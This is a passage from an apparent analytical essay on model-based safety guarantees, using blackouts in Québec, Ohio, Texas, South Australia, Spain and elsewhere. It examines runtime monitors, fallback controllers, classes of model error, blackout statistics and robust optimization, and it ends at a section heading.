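Dalrymple and colleagues' runtime monitor would make such interventions less dependent on people. The usual design is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An advanced controller, too complicated to verify fully, runs the system most of the time. A simpler, verified controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches control between the two.

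The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still succeed. A car heading toward a wall at 60 miles per hour from 30 feet away has not hit anything yet, but the brakes can no longer save it. Engineers therefore define a set R of recoverable states. From any state in R, the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely, whatever disturbances the model allows. In state x, the monitor lets the advanced controller take action u only if

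f(x, u, d) ∈ R for every d ∈ D

where f gives the next state and D is the set of disturbances that the model allows. If the condition fails, the simple controller takes over while the system is still in R. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, provided that every disturbance stays within D.

With this design, nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe. In a variant called black-box simplex, the monitor looks only a step or two ahead and checks whether the backup could recover from there. Short checks are easier to prove correct, but they still rely on D.

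The Texas figures show how much depends on D. ERCOT's first cut took about six minutes to bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. Between 1:44 and 1:49, the frequency fell by about 0.06 Hz per minute. If an order takes six minutes to work and the fall continues at that rate, ERCOT has to give the order by the time the frequency reaches

59.4 + 6 × 0.06 ≈ 59.8 Hz

to keep it from dropping below 59.4. The order at 1:45 went out at 59.82 Hz, just early enough by this estimate. But it was for only 1,000 MW, and plants lost 1,712 MW in the next few minutes. To calculate R correctly, a monitor would have needed an upper limit on how quickly plants could fail, and ERCOT's planners had badly underestimated how many could fail at all.

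### How much warning the failures gave

A monitor can also check whether reality is still within D, but this helps only if the signs appear early enough for the fallback to work. The warning times in the table end at the collapse or main cascade, except for Texas, where they end at 1:51 a.m., when the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz.

| Case | Early sign | Clear sign | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec, 1989 | Voltage fluctuations the evening before: hours | First compensator disconnects: 84 seconds | Lower flows and suspended relays, but nobody had prepared this |
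| Ohio, 2003 | Alarms stop: nearly two hours | First of FirstEnergy's major lines fails: one hour | Load shedding around Cleveland and Akron, without an effective plan |
| Arizona–California, 2011 | IID's program predicts a transformer overload: 55 minutes | IID's transformers overload: 11 minutes | Load shedding in San Diego, which nobody ordered |
| South Australia, 2016 | Repeated voltage dips: about two minutes | Wind farms cut output: seconds | None that worked in time |
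| Texas, 2021 | Forecast of severe cold: a week | Reserves fall below 2,300 MW: 1 hour 40 minutes | Load shedding, which worked |
| Rogers, 2022 | None known | Routes flood the core: minutes | Restoring the filter, but engineers lost access |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Voltage jumps by about 30 kV: 90 minutes | Granada transformer disconnects: 27 seconds | More reactors, or a gas plant that needed 90 minutes to start |

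Monitoring software would have helped most in Ohio, where it could have detected within minutes that the alarms had stopped, while operators still had time to disconnect customers. In Québec and South Australia, only an automatic fallback could have acted quickly enough once there was a clear sign of trouble. In Spain, even an automatic fallback would have needed equipment that could absorb reactive power within seconds.

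The early signs gave more time, but they were ambiguous, because a voltage jump or an unexpected reading usually has a harmless explanation. A monitor that checks a grid every five minutes and wrongly reports a mismatch once in a thousand checks would trigger the fallback by mistake about 105 times a year, while a real mismatch on the scale of these blackouts might come once in a decade or two. If the fallback means disconnecting customers, operators would soon switch off the monitor. A milder first response, such as reducing flows on the main lines, would make false alarms easier to tolerate.

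Detecting a mismatch is also easier than working out what it means. Zou (2026) writes in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a deployed system must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its validation still hold, and determine what any change means for safe operation. Railway transformers disconnected in Spain on the morning of the blackout, which was a visible sign but not an obvious warning about other transformers.

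### The fallback needs a model too

A warehouse robot can often stop safely when its monitor reports a problem, but a power grid can't, because a shutdown is what everyone is trying to avoid. The grid's fallback has to keep part of it running, so engineers have to prove that the fallback is safe too, and that proof relies on a model of the fallback.

The fallback's model can be wrong as well. For example, load shedding reduced the fuel supply in Texas and raised an already high voltage in Spain. A simple controller is easier to verify than an advanced one, but its model can still omit effects like these.

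If load shedding fails, the last resort is a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power. A few generators can start on their own. Operators use one to energize a line to another power plant, whose pumps and fans need electricity before it can run. They then connect customers gradually, keeping supply and demand in balance, and eventually join the separately powered sections of the grid, called islands. One generator in each island usually has to hold the frequency constant while the others share the changes in demand.

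The cold that threatened to shut down the ERCOT grid also disabled equipment for restarting it. ERCOT had 28 black start units. At about 1:45 a.m. on February 15, as the frequency was falling fastest, six of them were out of service or could not reach full output, which removed 14 percent of total black start capacity. Over the whole storm, 82 percent of the units had an outage, lost output or failed to start at some point. All 28 used natural gas as their primary fuel, although some could also burn oil.

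FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) found a similar gap in ERCOT's restart planning. ERCOT had used simulations to confirm that it had enough black start units, but the simulations assumed an uninterrupted gas supply. One transmission company also said that some generators had little experience holding the frequency constant, and that no verified list existed of units that could. For contracts starting in 2024, ERCOT planned to require enough fuel on site for 72 hours at full output, though it could grant exemptions if too few units qualified.

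Neighboring grids can make a restart much easier. After the 2003 blackout, several areas restarted with power from their neighbors, but Texas might have taken much longer if its grid had gone down in 2021, according to Largey's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021). A December 2022 update by FERC and NERC listed proposed links from Texas of 2,000 MW to the eastern grid and 1,500 MW to the western one. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended the restart study to those two grids.

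### What automation may do to operators' skills

A verified controller could probably have handled some of ERCOT's emergency better than people did. It could have tracked how fast plants were failing and ordered larger power cuts sooner, without phoning transmission companies. But restarting a grid takes people who can inspect damaged equipment, switch it by hand and agree with other companies on what to connect next. If automation runs the grid on ordinary days, those people may get less practice.

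In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to take over in the most difficult situations with little recent practice. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined the results of 18 experiments, supports part of her argument. With more automation, people generally performed better on routine tasks and had a lower workload, but they did worse when the automation failed, especially if it had been choosing actions as well as supplying information.

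Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control mostly held up, even though some said they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing instrument failures. Grid operators would need similar mental skills to take over from an automated controller, since they would first have to work out which lines were in service and which readings to trust.

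Evidence from pilots may not apply directly to control rooms, and training can replace some of the lost practice. After the Texas storm, FERC and NERC recommended that operators rehearse load shedding on a simulator at least once a year, including scenarios as severe as February 2021 and the restoration afterward. In a 2023 study, they found that companies doing extra restart tests and training used the results to correct their restoration plans. Regular practice can therefore improve the model behind the fallback as well as the operators' skills, but companies would have to keep paying for it even in years when the automation works.

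## What the models missed, compared across cases

Monitors and fallbacks can limit the harm from a wrong model, whatever the error is. To prevent the error, someone has to know which part of the model is likely to be wrong and be able to correct it before the failure. Sorting the major failures by whether each of these conditions was met gives a rough idea of how often prevention was possible.

### A classification with two axes

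One axis is the part of the model that was wrong: the present state, the boundary, the list of hazards, equipment behavior, the range or joint distribution of inputs, software behavior, or recovery. The other is what people knew before the event:

- Unknown to science: nobody had described this kind of condition.
- Known elsewhere: specialists or another company knew about it, but the operator's model left it out.
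- Judged unlikely: the operator knew about it but planned as if it would not happen.
- Not acted on: the model represented it correctly, but nobody responded in time.

Most of these events involved several errors, and the table lists the one whose correction would probably have prevented the most harm. Prior knowledge means knowledge of the kind of condition, so a software bug counts as known elsewhere if programmers already understood bugs of that kind. AWS has two rows because its recovery failed for a separate reason. An asterisk marks a placement that readers could reasonably dispute.

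| Case | Part of the model | Prior knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec, 1989 | List of hazards | Known elsewhere* | Engineers had recorded storm currents in transformers since 1969, but the utility's contingency list had no event that disabled seven compensators. |
| AT&T, 1990 | Software behavior | Known elsewhere* | Programmers knew that the timing of messages can expose faults, but AT&T's tests missed the timing that crashed its switches. |
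| Ohio, 2003 | Present state | Known elsewhere* | Other companies had evidence of line failures that FirstEnergy's operators and MISO's software missed. |
| Arizona–California, 2011 | Boundary | Known elsewhere* | California's grid operator knew that a 600 MW plant was out of service, but IID and APS did not. |
| South Australia, 2016 | Equipment behavior | Known elsewhere | The turbines' software counted voltage dips, but the models that owners gave the grid operator did not. |
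| Texas, 2021 | Range and joint distribution of inputs | Judged unlikely* | ERCOT had records of equally severe cold and of mass outages, but no scenario combined them. |
| Facebook, 2021 | Software behavior | Known elsewhere* | Engineers knew that checking tools can have bugs, but nothing else stopped the command that this tool let through. |
| Rogers, 2022 | Range of inputs | Judged unlikely* | Rogers rated the change as low risk, although it let in more routes than the core routers could hold. |
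| Winter Storm Elliott, 2022 | Equipment behavior | Known elsewhere | Investigators had reported 13 months earlier that plants often froze above their stated temperature limits. |
| Optus, 2023 | Equipment behavior | Known elsewhere | Default settings made overloaded routers disconnect, but Optus had no plan for losing its whole network. |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Equipment behavior | Judged unlikely* | High voltage had disconnected Spanish plants for years, but the operator's study assumed that all plants would follow the rules. |
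| AWS, 2025 (DNS) | Software behavior | Known elsewhere* | AWS's engineers knew how to model such races but had no model of this system. |
| AWS, 2025 (recovery) | Recovery | Known elsewhere | Facebook and Rogers had restored service gradually to avoid overloads, but AWS had no procedure for EC2's queues. |

### What the count shows

Ten of the thirteen rows fall under "known elsewhere" and three under "judged unlikely." None involves a kind of condition that was unknown to science.

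The disputed placements could change the split. Ohio and Arizona–California might belong under "not acted on," because FirstEnergy's computers still held largely correct measurements and IID's program predicted the transformer overload 44 minutes before the line failed. "Judged unlikely" implies somebody weighed the odds, which is doubtful for Texas, Rogers and Spain. ERCOT said it had not assigned likelihoods to its scenarios, Rogers relied on a scoring program, and Red Eléctrica assumed plants would comply. Depending on these judgments, "known elsewhere" covers between eight and thirteen rows, which is a majority either way.

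The choice of cases matters more, because picking failures to illustrate every part of a model guarantees a spread across the first axis. The four rows for equipment behavior therefore don't show that it is the most common weakness. The second axis is less affected, but all these events had public investigations, and investigators look for warnings. Even if the thirteen rows were a random sample, finding none that was unknown to science would still be consistent with a true share as high as 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

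### Did somebody know beforehand?

In all thirteen rows, somebody knew about the general kind of condition the model missed. That is a weak test, since knowing that "software has bugs" would pass it. Seven rows seem to pass a stricter test, that somebody knew the specific fact the model lacked: Ohio, Arizona–California, South Australia, Texas, Elliott, Optus and Spain. In the other six, there is no sign that anyone had noticed the particular fault or foreseen the particular overload. So the expectation that most conditions were known to someone holds, but only narrowly on the stricter test.

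In some cases, the operator itself had received the warning. On February 14, 2011, FERC ordered its inquiry into the earlier Texas freeze, after outages affected about 4.4 million electricity customers in Texas and the West (FERC 2011). Exactly ten years later, ERCOT's demand reached a record, and the 2021 blackouts followed.

An operator can also lose knowledge it once had, a failure that none of the four categories covers. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* found that FirstEnergy had not retained the findings of earlier studies on voltage collapse around Cleveland and Akron. The company disclosed its lowered voltage limits in filings to FERC, but nobody challenged the limits.

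Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose engineers know of 500 conditions that their models leave out, and every ten years one of them causes a blackout. After each blackout, investigators will find that somebody knew about the condition that caused it. But beforehand, a manager would have had to pick the right condition out of 500 or pay to deal with them all.

### Perrow's normal accidents

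In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators can't fully anticipate. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow also warned that safety devices add interactions of their own.

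Perrow's theory fits the 2011 blackout well. A scheme meant to protect one transformer disconnected generators in Mexico, which pushed more power onto the last route into San Diego. The theory also fits the AWS race condition, which arose between redundant copies of a program. It fits the Ohio case less well, because operators there had an hour between the first major line failure and the cascade. It also adds little to the explanation of frozen pipes in Texas.

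If Perrow is right, a better model prevents some accidents but can't include every interaction. A grid with 10,000 elements has about 50 million possible pairs of failures and 170 billion groups of three. Planners can narrow these down with data. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) uses utility records to find groups of connected lines that failed in the same minute, then generates more groups with similar statistics, because past outages don't cover every credible combination. But those groups contain only lines, so planners would not have found South Australia's dip counter by studying them.

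### Leveson's control structures

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In STAMP, the systems-theoretic model she set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when that model and the process diverge. The first axis of the table describes the same kind of divergence, but STAMP also covers the managers and regulators above the operator, who set the limits and are supposed to receive reports when something is wrong.

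This helps explain why errors lasted so long. In 2011, several transmission operators, including APS, told investigators that next-day studies were or should be the regional coordinator's job, but the coordinator did not intend its studies to replace theirs. IID's policy was to run a study every day, but FERC and NERC found that it ran one at most twice a week between April and October. On other days it updated the forecasts and referred to an old study, and it seems to have done this for the day of the blackout. In 2003, MISO had delegated much of its oversight to the companies it oversaw, and NERC had no systematic way to check whether anyone had carried out the recommendations from earlier blackouts.

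Unlike Perrow, Leveson does not conclude that such accidents are unavoidable. But STAMP implies that even a better model will become outdated unless someone is responsible for each of its assumptions and notices when it stops being true.

In an October 2026 survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly classify errors in AI systems that learn a model of their surroundings. They sort the errors into six stages: the data a system takes in, its picture of the current situation, its predictions, its choice of a plan, the actions it carries out and what it learns from the results. Ohio's missing line statuses would fall under the first two stages and Spain's relay settings under predictions. The stages don't show whether anybody knew of the error beforehand, but the survey adds a useful test, under which an error matters if correcting it would change a decision about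 safety. MISO's outdated line data mattered by that test, because accurate data would have changed "secure" to "insecure" at 15:10.

### Why large blackouts are not rarer

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and their colleagues study the whole record of blackouts instead of individual ones. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, used reports to NERC from 1984 to 2006. Above a few hundred megawatts, the chance that a blackout exceeds size x roughly follows a power law:

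P(S > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The estimates of α for demand lost range from about 0.8 to 1.2, which gives the power law a heavy tail. If α is 1, blackouts above 10,000 MW are a tenth as common as those above 1,000 MW. Under an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, they would be about one eight-thousandth as common.

If the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size, blackouts ten times as large and a tenth as common add as much to the total risk as the smaller ones. For the western grid, Carreras and colleagues estimated that blackouts above 1,000 MW carry more risk than medium-sized ones. The estimates are uncertain because large blackouts are rare, and the power law is a poor fit for the eastern data on lost demand. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), which uses outage data from five US utilities, warns that heavy tails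 make even the average cost of a large blackout hard to estimate.

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, explain the heavy tail by how close grids operate to their limits. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. As long as λ is below 1, one initial failure leads to an expected total of

1 / (1 − λ)

failures, which is 2 if λ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Near λ = 1, the sizes of cascades follow a power law. A heavier load raises λ, because each component has less room for power from the others. In a simplified model with 1,000 identical components, λ reached 1 when the average load was 80 percent of the level at which a component fails. At 90 percent, there was an 80 percent chance that all 1,000 would fail.

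Economic pressure may keep grids near that point. When blackouts are rare, companies let growing demand use up spare capacity. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved, and the cycle starts again. When Dobson and colleagues simulated this process, average line loading settled at about 70 percent and the blackout sizes resembled those in NERC's data.

This suggests two reasons why better models might not remove large blackouts. Engineers already design for the failures they consider likely, so the blackouts that still happen tend to involve something they left out, and correcting one omission doesn't remove the others. A better model can also reveal spare capacity, which companies may then use. To represent better operation, Dobson and colleagues ran a simulation in which overloaded lines could not fail while fewer than ten were overloaded. Small cascades became less common,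 but large ones became more common once the margins had readjusted.

That result comes from a simplified grid, and Dobson and colleagues leave open how close real grids are to this equilibrium. If each blackout shapes the grid for years afterward, blackout sizes should be correlated over long periods. The 2016 analysis of historical data found a mild correlation in the eastern grid and no clear one in the western grid.

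Other researchers doubt the explanation. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) note that some simulations produce mostly very small or very large blackouts. They tried to reconcile these results with the power law by varying how much overload lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail.

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) offers a simpler explanation. City populations also follow a power law, and when a grid splits, the shortage is roughly proportional to the size of the largest city that has lost part of its supply. In the paper's model, the distribution of city sizes determines the exponent α, and changes to the grid affect only how often large blackouts happen. Their frequency is proportional to L^α, where L is the share of line capacity in normal use. With the paper's value of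 1.37 for α, reducing L from 0.9 to 0.7 makes large blackouts about 29 percent less common, if the grid still splits in the same way. The paper's model of the German grid was too small to reproduce the power law, so the main support for the theory comes from US data and artificial networks.

Both explanations imply that large blackouts would continue even with better models, but they lead to different advice. Dobson and colleagues want operators to measure and limit how far failures spread, as well as meeting the N-1 criterion. Nesti and colleagues doubt that upgrading the network is the most effective response, and suggest investing in local generation and storage so that customers can get through a blackout.

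## How much conservatism would have been needed

Planners who don't know what their model leaves out can still protect themselves by assuming that conditions will be worse than the model predicts. How well this works depends on the kind of error. ERCOT could have covered the 2021 freeze by widening its ranges for demand and outages, because its calculation already included both. Hydro-Québec's list of contingencies didn't include a geomagnetic storm or its effects, so its planners had no range to widen.

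### Safe for every condition in a set

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematics for choosing an action when planners can give only a range for some of the conditions. An operator may take action x only if

f(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U

where u stands for the uncertain conditions, U is the set of conditions the operator guards against, and f measures how far the grid would exceed a limit. A negative f means there is room to spare. A verifier has to check the same requirement when its world model uses ranges instead of probabilities.

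Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to a 1973 paper by Soyster. In his version, all the uncertain parameters can take their worst values at once, which often makes the safe action very expensive. In 2004, Bertsimas and Sim added a budget of uncertainty, Γ, which limits how many parameters can differ from their expected values at once.

In an invented example, 100 power plants are due to supply 100 MW each, but each may deliver up to 20 MW more or less. If up to Γ plants can fall short by the full 20 MW, the operator needs 20Γ MW of reserves. The first 400 MW of reserves costs $5 per MW per hour, the next 400 MW costs $20, and anything beyond that costs $100.

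| Plants at their worst (Γ) | Reserves needed | Cost per hour | Upper limit on the chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 MW | $1,000 | 61% |
| 20 | 400 MW | $2,000 | 14% |
| 30 | 600 MW | $6,000 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 800 MW | $10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2,000 MW | $130,000 | 0 |

The last column, apart from the zero, comes from a theorem that Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, include in their survey. With n uncertain parameters, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most

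e^(−Γ²/(2n))

Preparing for 30 bad plants out of 100 is therefore enough to keep the chance of a shortage near 1 percent, and it costs less than a twentieth as much as preparing for all 100. This works because surpluses at some plants mostly offset shortfalls at others.

The theorem assumes the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. If a cold front lowered the output of every plant by 10 MW, each plant would still be well within its own range, but the total shortfall would be 1,000 MW, which is 400 MW more than an operator with 600 MW of reserves could cover.

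Budgets of this kind are among the most popular uncertainty sets in practice, according to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026). One use is deciding which power plants to run when the net supply at each substation is uncertain.

Robust methods can also protect against small errors in data. Bertsimas and colleagues chose investment portfolios from ten assets, using 300 months of past returns. When the past returns gave the exact probabilities, a method that assumed they did performed best. When the researchers changed each return at random by up to 2 percent, at least one of the robust methods always beat it, and the results of the method with a budget hardly changed. They ran only one random trial, though they describe its results as typical. The test also changed only the returns, not the way they determine a portfolio's value.

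### When the probabilities are uncertain too

A planner who guards against every condition in U treats likely and barely possible conditions alike. Distributionally robust optimization is less strict. The planner specifies an ambiguity set, a family of probability distributions that fit the evidence, and prepares for the worst distribution in it.

One common ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Under any of these distributions, a plan with a margin of Δ standard deviations fails with probability at most 1/(1 + Δ²). Keeping this bound to 1 percent requires a margin of about 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 if the distribution is known to be normal.

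Even this much caution might not have covered the Texas freeze. The earlier illustration had 100 generating units, each out of service 5 percent of the time, and a freeze in one winter out of a hundred that disabled 45 of them on average. In ordinary winters, the number out has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a planner with data only from those winters would prepare to lose 27 units, too few for an average freeze. If the data also included the freeze in its true proportion, the standard deviation would be about 4.6 and the planner would prepare to lose 51, which would be enough.

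Another kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the historical record. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. If the record contains no shortfalls, adding a 1 percent chance of a 2,000 MW shortfall means moving 1 percent of the probability by 2,000 MW, an average of 20 MW. A planner who guards against every distribution within 20 MW of the record therefore guards against that shortfall, even though the record contains none.

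Kuhn and colleagues point out that planners can reduce this distance as they collect more data. But mild winters reveal little about what a freeze does to power plants, and a planner who reduced the distance to 2 MW after a run of them would cover only a 0.1 percent chance of the same shortfall.

### Widening a range or adding a mechanism

Both methods are forms of numerical conservatism, which protects against errors in quantities that the model already contains. Structural conservatism adds a variable or mechanism that the model lacks, or allows for its effects without explaining them.

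Suppose a planner proves that f(x, u) ≤ −m for every u in U, so the grid always has a margin of at least m. In the real grid, the outcome also depends on a condition v that the model leaves out, and the correct function is g(x, u, v). The grid is sure to stay within its limits if

g(x, u, v) − f(x, u) ≤ m

The planner can't calculate the left side from a model without v. The margin may still be large enough, but only by luck.

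In the example with 100 plants, the operator bought 600 MW of reserves to cover deviations of 20 MW. Those reserves would also cover the sudden loss of six whole plants, which the model doesn't include. But if each plant that disconnects raises the voltage and causes others to disconnect, as in Spain, even 2,000 MW of reserves might not stop the cascade, because reserves replace lost power rather than control voltage.

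The table gives a rough estimate of the smallest change that would have covered each failure. Each estimate starts from the model or test that the operator relied on, and some would differ with another starting point.

| Case | Smallest change to the model | Kind | Margin that might have worked by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec, 1989 | Let all seven compensators disconnect together | Structural | Much lower flows from James Bay |
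| AT&T, 1990 | Let calls arrive at any moment while a switch updates its records | Structural | None, since the duplicate processors had the same flaw |
| Ohio, 2003 | Treat lines without a confirmed status as possibly out | Numerical | – |
| Arizona–California, 2011 | Let about 320 MW more flow in from neighboring grids | Numerical | – |
| South Australia, 2016 | Let wind farms cut output after repeated voltage dips | Structural | About 456 MW of spare capacity on the link to Victoria |
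| Texas, 2021 | Let demand reach 76,819 MW with 34,000 MW of generation unavailable | Numerical | – |
| Facebook, 2021 | Let the audit tool approve a dangerous command | Structural | None |
| Rogers, 2022 | Let any number of routes reach the core | Numerical | – |
| Winter Storm Elliott, 2022 | Let plants freeze well above their stated temperature limits | Numerical | – |
| Optus, 2023 | Let all routers with the same limit disconnect together | Structural | Higher limits |
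| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Let plants disconnect at lower voltages, and let each loss raise the voltage | Structural | More equipment to absorb reactive power |
| AWS, 2025 (DNS) | Let one Enactor fall behind at any step | Structural | None, since another copy could cause the same race |
| AWS, 2025 (recovery) | Let requests that time out return to the queue | Structural | More capacity to renew leases |

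Covering eight of the thirteen failures would have required a structural change to the model. Wider ranges alone would have missed several of the best-documented ones. The proportion depends on which failures the table includes, so it doesn't show how common structural errors are.

### What the numerical cases would have needed

ERCOT would have found a shortage in Texas if it had combined the worst values in its existing ranges. To cover what happened, it would have had to raise its highest demand figure by 14 percent and its highest figure for unavailable generation, including low wind, by 77 percent. With both changes, its formula gives a shortage of about 28,300 MW, or a third of the capacity it was counting on. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a peak.

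Someone would still have had to act on such a warning. MISO had one that winter. FERC and NERC report that its worst-case scenario, which combined extreme demand with the highest outages of the previous five years, showed reserves 5,591 MW too low. MISO still expected to have enough generation, though it recognized that such a combination could be difficult to manage. In February, it relied heavily on imports and still had to disconnect some customers.

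The 2011 blackout shows how a wide enough range of inputs can make up for something missing from a model. The Imperial Irrigation District (IID) did not model the Arizona line that failed, but it did model the power entering from its neighbors. If IID had allowed for the additional power that the failure pushed onto the lower-voltage networks, about 320 MW, it could have found the overload without knowing where the power came from. But without a model of its neighbors' lines, it would have had little reason to choose 320 MW over 30 MW.

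In Spain, a stricter voltage limit might also have helped, depending on how operators applied it. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage there was still below the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses, so a check of present voltages would have passed. An N-1 check that applied the same limit after a loss would have failed, because the voltage rose to 424 kV after the transformer disconnected. With that check, operators could have avoided that state without knowing that the next plants would disconnect too early, but the limit would have protected them only by luck.

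### The cost of guarding against more failures at once

The obvious way to make the N-1 criterion more cautious is to require a grid to survive two or three simultaneous losses. For a grid with 10,000 elements, a computer that checks a thousand cases per second would need 14 hours for the 50 million pairs and more than five years for the 167 billion triples. Hydro-Québec lost seven compensators, and checking every group of seven elements at that rate would take about 60 trillion years.

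Computers can sometimes avoid checking each group. In the example with 100 plants, the shortfalls add up, so the worst case for any Γ is the Γ largest shortfalls. Bertsimas and Sim showed how to express this requirement as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But failures on a grid interact. Losing either of two lines may be harmless while losing both overloads a third, so ranking the individual losses can miss the worst pair.

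The planner has to check each failure added to the list, and the grid also has to be able to survive it. Five identical 1,000 MW lines can together deliver 4,000 MW if one may fail, 3,000 MW if two may fail, and nothing if all five may fail.

Planners can avoid much of this cost by adding cases in which a group of components fails together because they share something, such as a relay setting, a fuel supply, a software version or a location. 200 such groups add only 200 cases to check. For Québec, one extra case would have been enough. But this saves money only if the groups are small. If every power plant in Texas belongs to one group because all are exposed to the same cold, the planner has to prepare for losing them all, or work out what share the cold can disable.

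### What it would have cost to winterize Texas

Texas could also have reduced its outages, so that a cautious model could include fewer of them. Shortly after the storm, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated what this would cost.

| Measure | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Winterizing new oil and gas wells | $20,000 to $50,000 per well, or $85 million to $200 million a year |
| Winterizing all 162 gas-fired power plants | Up to $95 million in total |
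| Internally heated blades for new wind turbines | $400,000 per turbine |

*Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, by Golding, Kumar and Mertens, concludes that the first two measures are affordable compared with the harm from the blackout. Fitting heated blades to turbines already in service would not be feasible, but better coatings and lubricants would prevent most icing at lower cost. Giving gas facilities priority for electricity could be cheaper still.

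Golding and colleagues estimated that each megawatt-hour of lost power costs firms $6,733 and households $117.60, a measure called the value of lost load. At those values, power cuts averaging about 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours cost $4.3 billion. Assuming that such cold comes once a decade, they concluded that Texas should spend no more than $430 million a year to prevent the cuts.

This limit is probably far too low. At $117.60 per megawatt-hour, a home that would have used 3 kilowatts throughout the cuts lost about $25 worth of electricity. That figure leaves out burst pipes, deaths from cold, and the more than 14 million people who had to boil their water. Golding and colleagues also cite early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the total economic loss. Quartz's *Is winterizing the Texas electrical grid worth the cost* gives a range of $80 billion to $155 billion.

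Winterization could save less than the total losses, because the freeze would have done some damage even with the power on. The expected savings also depend on how often such freezes are assumed to occur. Cold as severe as in 1989 and 2021 has occurred roughly once every 35 years, but that estimate is very uncertain.

| Loss that prevention would avoid | Yearly limit if once in 10 years | Yearly limit if once in 35 years |
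|---|---|---|
| $4.3 billion | $430 million | $120 million |
| $80 billion | $8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $130 billion | $13 billion | $3.7 billion |

Only the top right figure is below the highest estimate for winterizing wells. If winterization prevented a tenth of an $80 billion loss once in 35 years, it would be worth about $230 million a year, slightly more than that estimate. So numerical conservatism would probably have been worth its cost in Texas, although the estimates cover only gas plants, wells and turbines, and many other measures are left out.

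Winterization doesn't prevent every failure. Golding (2023), in *Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events*, found that new rules had fixed many of the shortcomings but that power plants and gas facilities still failed in the cold of December 2022. A planner who pays for winterization should therefore reduce the outage range only as far as later performance justifies.

In 2024, the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a reliability standard for ERCOT's grid under which a shortage of generation should force load shedding no more than once in ten years on average. With a small allowance for exceptions, the cuts should last less than 12 hours and stay small enough for utilities to rotate them safely. The 2021 cuts broke both limits. Because the standard accepts occasional short cuts, it costs less to meet than a rule against any load shedding. But ERCOT tests compliance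 by simulation, so the result still depends on how many plants the cold disables in the simulation.

### When a guarantee becomes vacuous

A guarantee can become so cautious that it is vacuous, either because no useful action satisfies it or because it gives no useful information. The first happens when every action x has some condition u in U for which f(x, u) is greater than zero. If the grid in the earlier example has only 1,500 MW of reserves, it can't meet the constraint for Γ = 100, which requires 2,000 MW. The second happens when the verifier can prove only that the chance of harm is at most 100 percent.

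Many non-vacuous guarantees are too restrictive to use. In the two-line example from Ohio, if either line might already be out, N-1 allows no power to reach the city. If the operator stops all deliveries to satisfy the verifier, the operator causes the blackout it was trying to prevent.

Supporters of model-based guarantees reply that a model can be sound without being precise, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for an overapproximation where feasible. Critics doubt that a model broad enough to be sound would still permit useful actions.

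Some of the cases support the reply. Rogers didn't need to predict how many routes would arrive, because a router can discard the excess. South Australia's grid operator wouldn't have needed to know about the dip counter if its model had allowed for any group of wind farms losing output during a storm. It would have had to leave more spare capacity on the link from Victoria, but only when storms were forecast.

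An imprecise model still has to contain the right quantities. If Red Eléctrica had assumed that any solar plant might disconnect but had calculated only whether supply matched demand, it would have bought spare generation, but it also needed to calculate voltage and reactive power. At Facebook, making a model of the network less precise would not have helped, because the bug was in the tool that checked the commands.

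The planner also has to decide which plants can fail together. A model in which plants fail only one at a time would not have covered Texas, South Australia or the loss of generation in Spain. Assuming that any combination could fail would have covered all three, but no grid could operate under that assumption. A useful model has to include the combinations that a common cause can produce and exclude most of the others. Engineers can find some of these combinations without predicting what will trigger them, by listing which equipment shares a setting, supplier or fuel source. Hydro-Québec could have made such a list for its seven compensators, but in Spain much of the information about the plants belonged to their owners and manufacturers.

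## Whether the record counts against model-based guarantees

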